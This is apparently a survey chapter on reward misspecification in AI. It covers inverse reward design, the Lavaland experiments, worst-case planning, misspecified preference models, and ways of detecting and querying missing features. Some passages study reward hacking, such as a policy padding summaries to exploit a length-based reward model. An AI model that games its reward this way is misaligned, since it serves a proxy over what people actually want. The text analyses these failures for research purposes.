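Companies might design rewards in a similar way. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Dylan Hadfield-Menell imagines a maker of household robots that fills a warehouse with mock living rooms. Its engineers adjust the reward until the robots behave well there. When a robot leaves the warehouse, its developers have the reward and also know which rooms the engineers tested it in.

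### What a written reward is evidence of

Inverse reward design (IRD) is the problem of inferring the true reward from the written one, which serves as the proxy. It assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that produce good behavior in the training environment:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behavior the proxy produces in training)

The constant β describes the designer's skill. At β = 0 the designer picks a proxy at random, and at very high β almost always picks one of the best.

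Suppose Alice's training map offers two routes. One goes around a lawn over six squares of dirt, and the other crosses the lawn over two squares of dirt and two of grass. The robot loses 1 point for each dirt square. Alice can write a proxy that sends the robot around the lawn or one that sends it across, and she writes the one that sends it around. The table compares two candidates for the true reward, with β = 1.

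| Candidate true reward | Going around | Going across | Chance that Alice writes the first proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass costs 3 per square | −6 | −8 | 88% |
| Grass costs 1 per square | −6 | −4 | 12% |

If the two candidates were equally probable beforehand, Bayes' rule now gives the first a probability of 88%. Alice's choice is therefore good evidence that she dislikes driving on grass.

Alice's reward function provides no evidence about lava. Neither route crosses any, so every number in the table stays the same whether a square of lava is worth −10 points or +10. The posterior for lava is therefore the same as the prior, even if her reward function contains a number for lava, because that number made no difference to the robot's behavior on the training map.

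The Bayesian reward heads described earlier also stay uncertain about features that the comparisons don't cover. IRD applies the same idea to an objective with no comparisons, only a formula and a record of where the designer tested it.

### Why the posterior is hard to compute

Going around the lawn is worth −6 under both candidates, so that number alone can't separate them. What separates them is the alternative Alice turned down, which would have been worse under the first candidate and better under the second. The alternatives enter through a normalizing constant:

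P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × wᵀφ) / Z(w)

Here w is a candidate set of weights, and φ contains the feature totals, such as the number of dirt squares, for the behavior the proxy produced in training. Z(w) sums exp(β × reward under w) over the behaviors that all possible proxies would have produced.

With two proxies, Z(w) has two terms. But real weights can take any value, so there are infinitely many proxies, and each term requires solving a planning problem to find out how the robot would behave. Markov chain Monte Carlo doesn't avoid this. It compares candidates by the ratio of their probabilities, which cancels the usual constant in Bayes' rule but not Z(w), because Z(w) differs from one candidate to the next. Statisticians call such a distribution doubly intractable.

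Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first samples a finite set of proxies, plans a route for each, and sums the results. The second is based on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. It plans a route with Alice's proxy on the training map, treats that route as if she had demonstrated it β times, and replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over routes. A more skilled designer therefore counts as having given more demonstrations.

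The paper describes planning as a bottleneck even for these small maps. For a language model, the equivalent of planning with a proxy is training a policy on it, so sampling 1,000 proxies could require 1,000 training runs.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD on Lavaland, a set of simulated grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, with dirt and grass in nearly the same proportions as before. There were four conditions:

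| Condition | What the robot observes | Why the proxy fails on the test map |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A separate indicator for each terrain, including lava | Nothing in training tested the value of lava |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors, each with indicators for grass, dirt and target | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers whose distribution depends on the terrain | A reward fitted to the three known terrains gives lava an arbitrary value |
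| Classifier features | The same 50 numbers, but the proxy scores the output of a terrain classifier | The classifier has to label lava as one of the three known terrains |

In the first two conditions, the proxy was drawn at random. In the last two, the designer wanted to give the target 1 point, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2, and forgot that lava might exist. For the raw observations, the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 samples of the known terrains.

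A robot that combined IRD with cautious planning entered lava in a much smaller share of runs than one that maximized the proxy literally. In the reward-hacking condition, the sensors always agreed during training, so a reward that relied on the first sensor fitted Alice's choice as well as one that relied on the second. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognized. The quotation example had the same ambiguity, because its comparisons determined *a* + *b* but not *a* and *b* separately.

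The raw-observation condition is the closest of the four to a real omission, because neither the designer nor the robot had a feature for lava. The robot still avoided lava about as well as in the first two conditions. Lava produced readings unlike those of the known terrains, and many of the reward functions that fitted the training behavior would have penalized them.

Both robots did worse with classifier features. The literal robot had a good chance of finding at least one lava square that the classifier had labeled as the target. The IRD robot considered only rewards that are linear in the 50 numbers, but the classifier's output is not linear in them. The robot therefore had to find a linear reward that reproduced the training behavior before it could work out how uncertain that reward was. This problem could also affect learned reward models, which depend on their inputs in far more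 complicated ways.

Lavaland is a favorable test in another respect. Lava was the only unfamiliar thing on the test maps, and it was always harmful. The measure counted only entries into lava, so a robot that avoided everything unfamiliar would have earned a perfect score.

No human designers took part, either, and the model of their mistakes is simple. Suppose the training map did contain a square of lava on the shortest route, but Alice overlooked it, so her proxy sends the robot straight through. That route scores −4 if lava has the same penalty as dirt and −14 if its penalty is 10 points larger, while the way around scores −6. At β = 1, IRD then favors the hypothesis that lava is harmless by about 2,600 to 1, because the model assumes that a designer who minded lava would hardly ever write that proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the designer's errors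 as independent and leave systematic errors to later work.

### From a wide posterior to a cautious plan

A wide posterior does nothing by itself. The obvious way to use it is to choose the route with the highest expected reward, but this throws the uncertainty away. When rewards are linear in the features,

Σ P(w) × wᵀφ = (average w)ᵀφ

so the robot acts as if the average weights were certain. If lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10 points per square, its average is 0. A dirt square costs 1 point, so the robot prefers the lava.

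Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore planned for the worst case. They sampled reward functions from the posterior and chose the route whose lowest reward across the sample was highest. The robot can take this minimum once for the whole route or separately at each step. Taking it at each step is more cautious because a different reward function can be the worst case for each square.

The stepwise version was substantially more robust in Lavaland, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute to the small sample of reward functions. Suppose each of three terrains gets a very low value in a tenth of the samples, independently of the others. A set of 100 samples will almost certainly include a low value for each terrain, but the chance that at least one sample has all three is only about 10%. The stepwise minimum can take each low value from a different sample. The result therefore doesn't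 necessarily conflict with that of Zhang and colleagues, whose single worst case for all of a policy's responses worked better than separate penalties. Their adversary could choose any weights within a region, so it didn't depend on a lucky draw.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose one sampled reward function puts the left route 2 points above the right one, and another puts it 1 point below. If the right route counts as zero, the left route's worst case is −1, and the robot goes right. If the left route counts as zero, the right route's worst case is −2, and the robot goes left. The robot chooses whichever route counts as zero unless every sampled reward function prefers the other. Planning by expected reward avoids this problem because shifting the zero changes every option's average by the same amount.

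Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points. The first was the robot's initial state, which makes staying put the default when the rewards are very uncertain. The second was the average feature totals from training, which makes the default similar to the behavior Alice saw. The third adjusts each reward function for how much reward it makes available across the whole map. The training averages worked best, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps that the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route. The researchers expect the best choice to depend on the situation; a robot in a burning building, for example, shouldn't stay put by default.

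### The pot of gold

The reasoning that keeps the robot out of lava also keeps it away from anything good that Alice didn't foresee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which appeared in no training map. Under the posterior it could be terrible, so a worst-case planner avoids it. The robot can use IRD to detect that Alice's reward contains no information about the gold, but not to find out whether she would want it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will have to ask her.

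Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, call the avoidance of every unfamiliar red floor overly conservative. They point out that a self-driving car should treat an unknown object on the road as a hazard, while a vacuuming robot that finds an unknown pattern on a carpet has much less to worry about. Their method accepts a posterior from IRD or from demonstrations, and maximizes

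λ × average reward + (1 − λ) × average reward in the worst cases

where λ is between 0 and 1, and the worst cases might be the worst 10% of the posterior. Suppose 100 sampled reward functions rate crossing an unfamiliar patch, relative to going around it. Ninety of them give 2 points, nine give −1 and one gives −20. The average is 1.51, the lowest value is −20, and the average of the worst ten is −2.9. A worst-case planner goes around the patch. With λ = 0.8, crossing it scores 0.63, so a vacuuming robot would go ahead, and with λ = 0.2 it scores −2.02, so a car would not.

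This makes the caution adjustable, but it doesn't help the robot tell gold from lava. If the posterior is symmetric around zero, the average is zero and the worst cases are negative, so every λ below 1 keeps the robot away from both.

Brown and colleagues also tried measuring reward relative to a human demonstrator. According to a follow-up, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), a robot that uses this reference point can imitate the demonstrator where the reward is uncertain and outperform the demonstrator where posterior uncertainty is low. The reference responses in AdvPO play a similar role.

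More recent work reaches the lava problem without a posterior. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the true reward has a correlation of r with the proxy on the states and actions that some reference policy visits. They then optimize for the worst reward function that satisfies this condition, which guarantees an improvement over the reference policy of at least

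r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(D − m²)

The improvement is measured in standard deviations of the true reward. Here m is the policy's gain in proxy reward, also in standard deviations, and D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the policy's behavior is from the reference policy's. With r = 0.8, m = 1 and D = 2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.2. If the policy moves further from the reference policy to earn the same proxy reward, so that D = 5, the bound falls to −0.4 and no longer guarantees any improvement.

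In five simulated environments, the method had better worst-case rewards than an earlier one that only penalized distance from the reference policy. But the guarantee covers only policies that stay within the states the reference policy sometimes visits. Outside those states, the correlation puts no limit on how bad the true reward could be, so the method treats good and disastrous states as equally dangerous. The developer also has to supply r, which is hard to estimate without access to the true reward.

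### One reward for each environment

Testing in more places should leave less for the designer to overlook. But a designer who wants one reward to work everywhere often has to fix it in one environment at the cost of breaking it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment and combine them with the IRD model:

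P(true reward | all proxies) ∝ P(true reward) × Π P(proxy i | true reward, environment i)

A map with grass and dirt provides evidence about the trade-off between them, a map with dirt and gravel provides evidence about another trade-off, and the product combines the evidence from both maps.

In one study, 30 people designed rewards for five grid maps. In another, 60 people designed rewards for a robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Participants adjusted the reward weights with sliders. Across both studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average than writing one joint reward. It also reduced regret, the reward lost compared with the best possible behavior, by 69.8% in new environments.

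The advantage was greatest when each grid map contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two terrains per map, either process was easy, and with all five, a single map was about as hard to design for as the whole set. Regret was also lower when few reward functions would have produced the desired route on a map. Such maps are harder for the designer, but a reward that works on one of them gives more information about the true reward.

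These studies don't test whether people notice an omission. Ratner and colleagues showed participants the correct route and asked them to find weights that produced it, so participants never had to think of what might matter. The robot also planned with the posterior's average, which, as Ratner and colleagues point out, disregards the uncertainty. If five environments contained no lava, the posterior for lava would stay as wide as before, and this planner would ignore that uncertainty.

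The product also assumes that the designer's mistakes are independent across environments. If Alice overlooked a square of lava on all five maps, the odds of 2,600 to 1 in favor of harmless lava would multiply to about 10¹⁷ to 1, even though a single habit of inattention could explain all five omissions. Ensembles have the same weakness when their members share an error.

### Uncertainty about one's own preferences

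If someone had asked Alice about lava, she would have said at once that the robot should avoid it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, call her situation specification uncertainty, which comes from not having spent enough time and effort on writing something down. They distinguish it from empirical uncertainty, which comes from not knowing facts about the world. They assume that a designer could in principle write out all of their preferences as a program. Before doing the work, the designer is uncertain which program that would be.

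Specification uncertainty is epistemic in the sense used so far, because more evidence can reduce it, but that evidence has to come from the designer. A robot could learn the temperature and chemistry of lava and be no closer to knowing what Alice would give up to avoid it.

Marklund and colleagues also argue that researchers should judge an agent by the designer's uncertainty rather than by the prior the designer programs into it, because that prior is part of the design and can be mistaken. In IRD, the wide posterior for lava is just the unchanged prior. If Alice had given the robot a prior in which every terrain is worth between −1 and 1 points, the posterior for lava would look fairly narrow, even though she had thought no more about lava. The problem is more serious if the prior excludes the true reward.

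Their paper proposes two reference points of its own for measuring how bad an outcome is. The baseline value is what the designer would get without deploying the agent. The orthogonal value is what the designer would get from events unrelated to human preferences, such as a city being replaced by random Minecraft blocks. In a small grid example, these values are 7.8 and 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has undone half the benefit of the existing situation. They reject the worst possible value as a reference because it describes a malicious agent, while the usual concern is an agent that does harm in pursuit of something else. Their argument is about evaluation, but it also matters for planning. If a worst-case planner used the baseline value as its reference, doing nothing would score zero under every reward function, so the planner would count it as safe however bad the situation was without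 the agent.

The amount of detail the designer would have to write down depends on what the agent can do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), by the same three researchers, studies agents that optimize a fixed objective defined over outcomes. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the objective contains a prohibitive amount of information about the designer's preferences. For scale, 100,000 preference comparisons contain at most 100,000 bits of this information, one per comparison. Under the same conditions, random or simple behavior is safe, and limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives good results.

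An agent that treated its objective as evidence of what the designer wanted would not be optimizing a fixed objective, but it would have no more information than an agent that was. Its posterior would stay wide for most of the outcomes it could bring about, so a worst-case planner would seldom move far from its reference point.

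## What happens when no available reward function fits what people want?

In Lavaland, the robot stayed uncertain about lava because the designer's reward contained no evidence about it. But if something the model can't represent influences people's choices and correlates with a feature it can represent, the learning method attributes the choices to that feature and becomes more certain of this with every comparison.

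### A narrow posterior on the wrong feature

Suppose readers always choose the more accurate of two summaries, but the reward model's only input is length. In every pair, one summary is exactly one unit longer (say 50 words), and the more accurate summary is the longer one 80% of the time. If the reward is w × length, the model predicts that readers choose the longer summary with probability σ(w). This matches their choices when

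w = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

With a flat prior and n comparisons, the posterior's standard deviation is about

1 / √(n × 0.8 × 0.2)

or 0.25 after 100 comparisons and 0.025 after 10,000. By then the 95% interval for w runs from 1.34 to 1.44. Readers don't care about length at all, so the right weight is zero, and accuracy is still missing from the model.

The usual checks don't reveal the problem. The model predicts 80% of held-out choices correctly with 80% confidence, so its calibration error is zero. Ensemble members trained on resampled data would differ in w by only about 0.025. But a policy that adds 250 words of padding to a summary gains 6.9 points, with a standard deviation of 0.13, and the model assigns a 99.9% probability to readers preferring the padded version. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the same effect by splitting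 a reward into a true part and a spurious part that optimization can amplify.

The learned weight also depends on which summaries the developer collected. If the more accurate summary had been the longer one in only 20% of pairs, w would have been −1.39 with the same small standard deviation, even though the readers' preferences were the same.

### What the theory says

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied this situation in general. Under certain conditions, as data accumulate, the posterior becomes confined to a set of parameter values that depends on the model, the values the prior allows, and the actual distribution of the data. This set contains only the true value when the model is correct, but an incorrect model can leave several values, and the posterior may never settle into a stable distribution over them. Berk (1970),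 in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior collapses to a single point even if the model is wrong.

That point is the parameter value whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution, as Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) explain in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*. In the length example, that divergence is zero, and the model fits the data it receives perfectly, because 80% is the best possible prediction given only the lengths. Only someone who also knows which summary was more accurate can tell that each choice was certain.

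The width of the posterior can be wrong too. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a model that assumes normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1. If the real standard deviation is 3, the posterior's 95% interval is a third of the proper width and contains even the best-fitting value only 49% of the time. The posterior is also too narrow in the length example if the 10,000 choices come from ten readers who judge the same 1,000 pairs and agree on every one. Their choices then contain no more information about w than 1,000 choices would, so the standard deviation should be 0.079, about three times the posterior's.

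A more flexible model doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved a similar convergence result for models with infinitely many parameters. A neural network whose only input is a response's length can learn any function of length, but it still has no information about accuracy.

Misspecification can also come from the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, so it can learn only rewards that some policy in its class implies. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, and raising the first response's score lowers the second's by the same amount. If nearly all the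 comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO learns scores of about 1, −1 and 0. It ranks the best response last, and the policy's average reward falls below its starting value, even with unlimited, error-free data. If most comparisons had been between the first two responses, DPO would have ranked the best one first.

The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable term to each response's score during training so that the policy's limits no longer distort the fit. Training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 14% with DPO and 32% with AuxDPO. The extra terms help because the comparisons contained information that the policy class could not express. They would not help with a consideration that the comparisons don't reflect.

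### Asking whether any hypothesis fits

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people. The push also happens to lower the arm, so the robot learns to stay closer to the table. Bobu and colleagues point out that even methods that track uncertainty about which hypothesis is correct do not account for the possibility that none is.

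Their later paper, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), adds that possibility to an ordinary model of human behavior:

P(input | θ, β) = exp(−β × cost of the input under θ) / Σ exp(−β × cost of each alternative under θ)

Here θ is a candidate objective, and β measures how closely the person's behavior follows it. Most methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues infer it together with θ and call it situational confidence. For a given θ, the best-fitting β is high if the person's path is among the best available under θ, and zero if it is no better than the average path. If β is low for every θ, no objective the robot can represent explains what the person did, and the robot can either stop and ask or ignore the input. As with rater reliability, only the product of θ and β affects the predictions,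 so Bobu and colleagues fix the length of θ at 1.

They tested this with 12 people who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf, over a laptop, to a table. The robot considered three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It compared 19 ways of weighting them, each with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

| What the participants tried to do | Did the robot have that feature? | Inference |
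|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | Correct, with high β, for 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low β for every objective |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | For some demonstrations, high β for avoiding the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, correct from all 12 |

From the different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot confidently but wrongly inferred that it should avoid the laptop. Other participants ignored the laptop, and with all 12 demonstrations combined, β was lower than when the robot had the right feature.

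For corrections made while the robot is moving, Bobu and colleagues use a faster estimate:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is the assumed cost of effort. With k = 7 and λ = 1, a push of 3.1 units when 3 would have been enough gives a β of 5.7. A push of 5 units gives a β of 0.22, which suggests that the person was trying to change something else, so the robot learns less from the correction.

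In data from 12 more people, β was significantly higher when the robot had the feature they were correcting (p = 0.0017). Another 12 people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, inferring β led to behavior closer to the intended objective than fixing β did (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two methods did equally well (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the inferred β (p = 0.0046), but their reports of whether the robot completed the task as they wanted did not differ significantly (p = 0.348). This is expected, because inferring β keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but does not teach it the missing feature.

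The corrections method also needs training examples in which the researchers know whether the robot had the relevant feature. They got these by hiding known features from the robot. A developer can do the same, but features that nobody has thought of may produce different patterns.

### When a missing feature looks like noise

In the length example, θ can only be 1 or −1, because length is the only feature and θ has a fixed size. The best fit is θ = 1 with β = 1.39. Readers who cared only about length but chose carelessly 20% of the time would give the same result. If accuracy and length were unrelated, β would be close to zero, correctly indicating that length doesn't explain the choices. This warning therefore fails when the missing consideration is correlated with one the model has, which is also when the posterior becomes confident in the wrong objective.

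Bobu and colleagues consider this confusion with noise perhaps their biggest limitation. It gets worse as the hypothesis space grows, because a richer model usually contains some objective that explains a single input. They propose collecting more, and more varied, input until no wrong hypothesis can explain all of it. In the length example, that would mean including more pairs in which the accurate summary is the shorter one. But a developer who doesn't know that accuracy is missing has little reason to look for such pairs.

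A low β is also ambiguous, as Bobu and colleagues acknowledge, because it can mean either a missing feature or a wrong model of how people behave. In the demonstrations near the table, the mathematically best path moves the cup down to the table at once and keeps it there, but most people lowered it gradually. Their demonstrations looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature. A similar ambiguity arises when a model of rater reliability treats people with different tastes as unreliable.

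Some methods assume that no feature is missing. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) assumes that the person's reward function is in the hypothesis space, and aims to learn it despite an unknown number of "false preferences". In the length example, the 20% of choices that favored the shorter summary would count as false, although they are the only evidence that readers wanted something other than length.

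### Options the person never had

A choice is informative only relative to the alternatives the person considered, so a learning method can also go wrong by assuming the wrong alternatives. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes she considered both bags infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

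A robot that is wrong about a person's options can draw the opposite conclusion about what she wants. Suppose she can take only two routes, which cross five and six squares of lava, and she takes the one with five. The robot wrongly believes that she could have crossed five, three or one. It considers whether each square of lava is worth −1 point or +1 point, with β = 1. Her choice favors −1 by 2.7 to 1 given her real options, but the robot would calculate odds of 55 to 1 in favor of +1. Situational confidence would not help, because if lava is good, her route is the best of those the robot imagines, so it would estimate β to be as high as possible.

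Freedman and colleagues measured such errors in four simulated grid maps with lava. The table gives the average regret, which here means how much less reward a robot gets than one that knows the person's real options.

| Was the best option open to the person? | Options the robot assumes | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the real ones | 0.04 |
| Yes | All the real ones and others | −0.04 |
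| Yes | Some of the real ones and others | −0.001 |
| No | All the real ones and others | 0.228 |
| No | Some of the real ones and others | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did no harm. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with regret as high as 24.7. A complete reversal is possible only in that row, because in the others the person's choice can't be the worst of all the options the robot assumes. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. Assuming too few also tended to make the robot overconfident.

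Preference comparisons can also have this problem, even though the developer knows which two responses the labeler was shown. A labeler who reads only the first paragraph of each summary is choosing between two opening paragraphs. But the reward model is trained as if the labeler had compared the complete summaries, including any invented quotations further down.

### Testing the fit of a language reward model

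A developer can look for choices that a reward model fails to explain, for example by comparing predicted and observed choices within groups of similar pairs. Suppose half the pairs in the length example differ by one unit and half by three, and readers choose the longer summary 80% of the time in both groups. The best single weight is then about 0.59, which predicts 64% for the first group and 85% for the second. With 5,000 pairs in each group, the sampling error is about 0.6 percentage points, far too small to explain the mismatch. But the developer might then switch to a more flexible model that predicts 80% for any difference in length. This would remove the mismatch, but the model would still leave out accuracy.

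Asking several readers about each pair gives a stronger test. If ten readers judge pairs that differ by one unit, the length model predicts that eight will choose the longer summary on average, with a variance of 1.6. In fact, all ten choose it in 80% of pairs and none do in the rest, a variance of 16. Under the model, a unanimous vote for the shorter summary has a probability of about one in ten million, but it happens in a fifth of the pairs. Careless readers would not agree this consistently, so the summaries must differ in some way that the model's inputs leave out. The test doesn't identify the difference, and it requires several labels for each pair.

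A developer can test whether a feature is missing by adding it to the model and checking whether predictions improve. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) added response length, signs of refusal, toxicity scores and similarity to the prompt to a model based on text embeddings. The best version predicted 83% of choices correctly, and adding all the features together helped much more than adding any one alone. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), a robotics paper, similarly judges whether a set of features is complete by how accurately a neural network can use it to predict people's choices. This approach can only confirm that a feature is missing after someone has thought of it.

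In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) find candidate features automatically. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each input using a few active features, on the difference between the embeddings of two responses. A language model then describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), which had a similar aim, compressed preference data into written principles that AI annotators then tested.

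Across seven datasets, Movva and colleagues' features predicted choices with an average AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. On average, the features captured 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance, with only about four active per pair. The list of readable features is incomplete because it misses the remaining third, but this gap can't show what the reward model is missing. Choices that neither predicts might reflect carelessness or a consideration that both omit.

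Annotators' written explanations provide more independent evidence because the autoencoder never received them. One of the datasets includes these explanations for some choices. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one feature active for that pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. The other 40% may reveal considerations that the features miss, although Movva and colleagues caution that explanations are often brief or noisy and that people struggle to describe their own reasoning.

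Their data selection points to the same omission as the length example. They tried to remove questions with objectively correct answers because correctness may dominate people's choices there and text embeddings are unlikely to encode it. A developer who applied the method to those questions might get a list of stylistic features that merely tend to accompany correct answers.

All these tests can detect a missing consideration only if it affected the recorded choices or explanations. If labelers never check quotations, a reward model trained on their judgments can pass all of the tests without accounting for whether quotations are accurate.

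## What should a system do once it has flagged a gap?

A cautious robot avoids a pot of gold as well as lava if it has no evidence to tell them apart. Pessimism about uncertain rewards likewise lowers the reward for a good summary in an unfamiliar format. Asking the right person one question could settle either case, but answers take time and money, so a system has to choose its questions carefully.

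### Choosing a question by what the answer would reveal

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a designer, again called Alice, who programs an assistant to buy flights. She wants cheap flights, but would pay $5 more to avoid a layover and $3 more to avoid a red-eye, an overnight flight. She writes a reward that penalizes price and layovers, and the best flight on the training list, a $7 nonstop, scores highest. She doesn't notice that she left out red-eyes, and the assistant later buys one because it is cheap.

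The assistant could have asked her to choose between some flights. A common way to select such a question is by its expected information gain:

expected information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term measures how hard the answer is to predict now. The second measures how hard it would be to predict if the assistant already knew Alice's reward, averaged over the rewards she might have. Subtracting the second term removes the uncertainty due to noise in her choices and leaves the uncertainty that her answer can reduce.

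Suppose the assistant assigns equal probability to Alice not minding red-eye flights and to her minding them as much as paying $3 more. Each dollar counts as one point in the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Question | Chance she picks the first flight if she doesn't mind red-eyes | Chance if she minds them | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 daytime or $6 red-eye | 12% | 73% | 0.30 bits |
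| $7 daytime or another $7 daytime | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| $6 daytime or $12 red-eye | 99.8% | 99.99% | About 0.001 bits |

The first question is the best because if Alice picks the $8 flight, the probability that she minds red-eyes rises from 50% to 86%. The answer to the second question is the least predictable, with a full bit of entropy, but all of that entropy is noise. A system that asked the question whose answer it could predict least would choose the second and waste her time.

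The formula subtracts noise, so it also tends to select questions that people find easier to answer, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes. The survey lists other criteria too. A system should vary its questions, because the best ones in a batch may all be about the same thing, and it should compute the next question quickly so that a person doesn't have to wait long.

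### Asking the designer about rewards

In active inverse reward design, Alice answers a series of queries instead of writing a single reward function. Each query offers a small set of reward functions, and she picks the one whose behavior she likes best. The system then updates its posterior with the inverse reward design model.

One query might offer two rewards that both ignore layovers, one that leads to buying the $6 red-eye and one that leads to buying the $8 daytime flight. The query is useful because neither flight is the one she wants most, so her choice shows how she ranks the worse options. A single written reward shows only which behavior is best on the training list. Small queries also take less computation, because the sum over all possible proxies shrinks to a sum over the few rewards in the query.

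Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on flight selection and grid navigation, each with 20 features. After as few as five answers, even small queries chosen at random led to better behavior in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing queries by information gain did substantially better still. In another version, the designer adjusts the weights of one or a few features while the system fixes the others at values that make the answer informative.

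*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extended the method to environments that a robot encounters in use. The robot collects them in batches and asks about each one, and it plans cautiously while it is still uncertain. In a simulated grid world, the original method came close to the best behavior after about 50 answers in one environment, but never completely identified the reward. The batch version identified it after 10 to 30 answers.

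When new features appeared with each batch, it needed about 40. But the robot's representation had included those features from the start, with a value of zero until they appeared. The experiment therefore shows that the robot can learn the value of something new, but it doesn't show that the robot can notice something it has no feature for.

The person has to answer every query separately for each environment. When Liampas used one overall answer per batch, the posterior did not converge on any reward function. The cautious planner also tended to stay near its starting point while it was uncertain, a problem known as blindness to success.

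### Finding what demonstrations left unclear

People often teach robots by demonstration, which raises the question of what a demonstration failed to convey. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, imagine a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. Their model of her behavior is

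P(path) ∝ exp( Σ βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ )

where φᵢ is the total of feature i along the path, θᵢ is how much she cares about it, and βᵢ is how consistently her demonstrations reflect that. Only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ affects the path, so the demonstrations cannot distinguish indifference from inattention. They can reveal that one or the other is present, because the feature varies more when nobody is controlling it.

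The robot first computes the variance of each feature across the demonstrations. These variances are hard to compare, since one feature may be a distance and another a tilt. Merker and colleagues therefore simulate demonstrators who control a feature and others who ignore it, and record how much the feature varies in each case. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every possible set of neglected features. Suppose the observed variance in laptop distance is four times as probable among demonstrators who ignore that distance as among those who control it. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, the probability that this person ignored it is 80%.

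The robot then tells her that it is unsure how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. It treats the new demonstrations mainly as evidence about the laptop, and the original ones mainly as evidence about everything else.

In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features and received up to five more. It generally recovered the true reward faster when it asked about the features it had detected than when it asked about random ones. The method also worked when the researchers added four irrelevant objects, such as an apple and a fork, because a language model first removed the features it classified as unimportant.

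They also ran a study in which 12 people guided a real robot arm by hand. Before giving new demonstrations, participants received no guidance, watched the robot's current attempt, or heard which feature was unclear. The table gives the resulting change in reward as a fraction of the full range of rewards among the test paths.

| Guidance | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| None | −0.018 |
| Watching the robot's attempt | −0.016 |
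| Naming the unclear feature | +0.021 |

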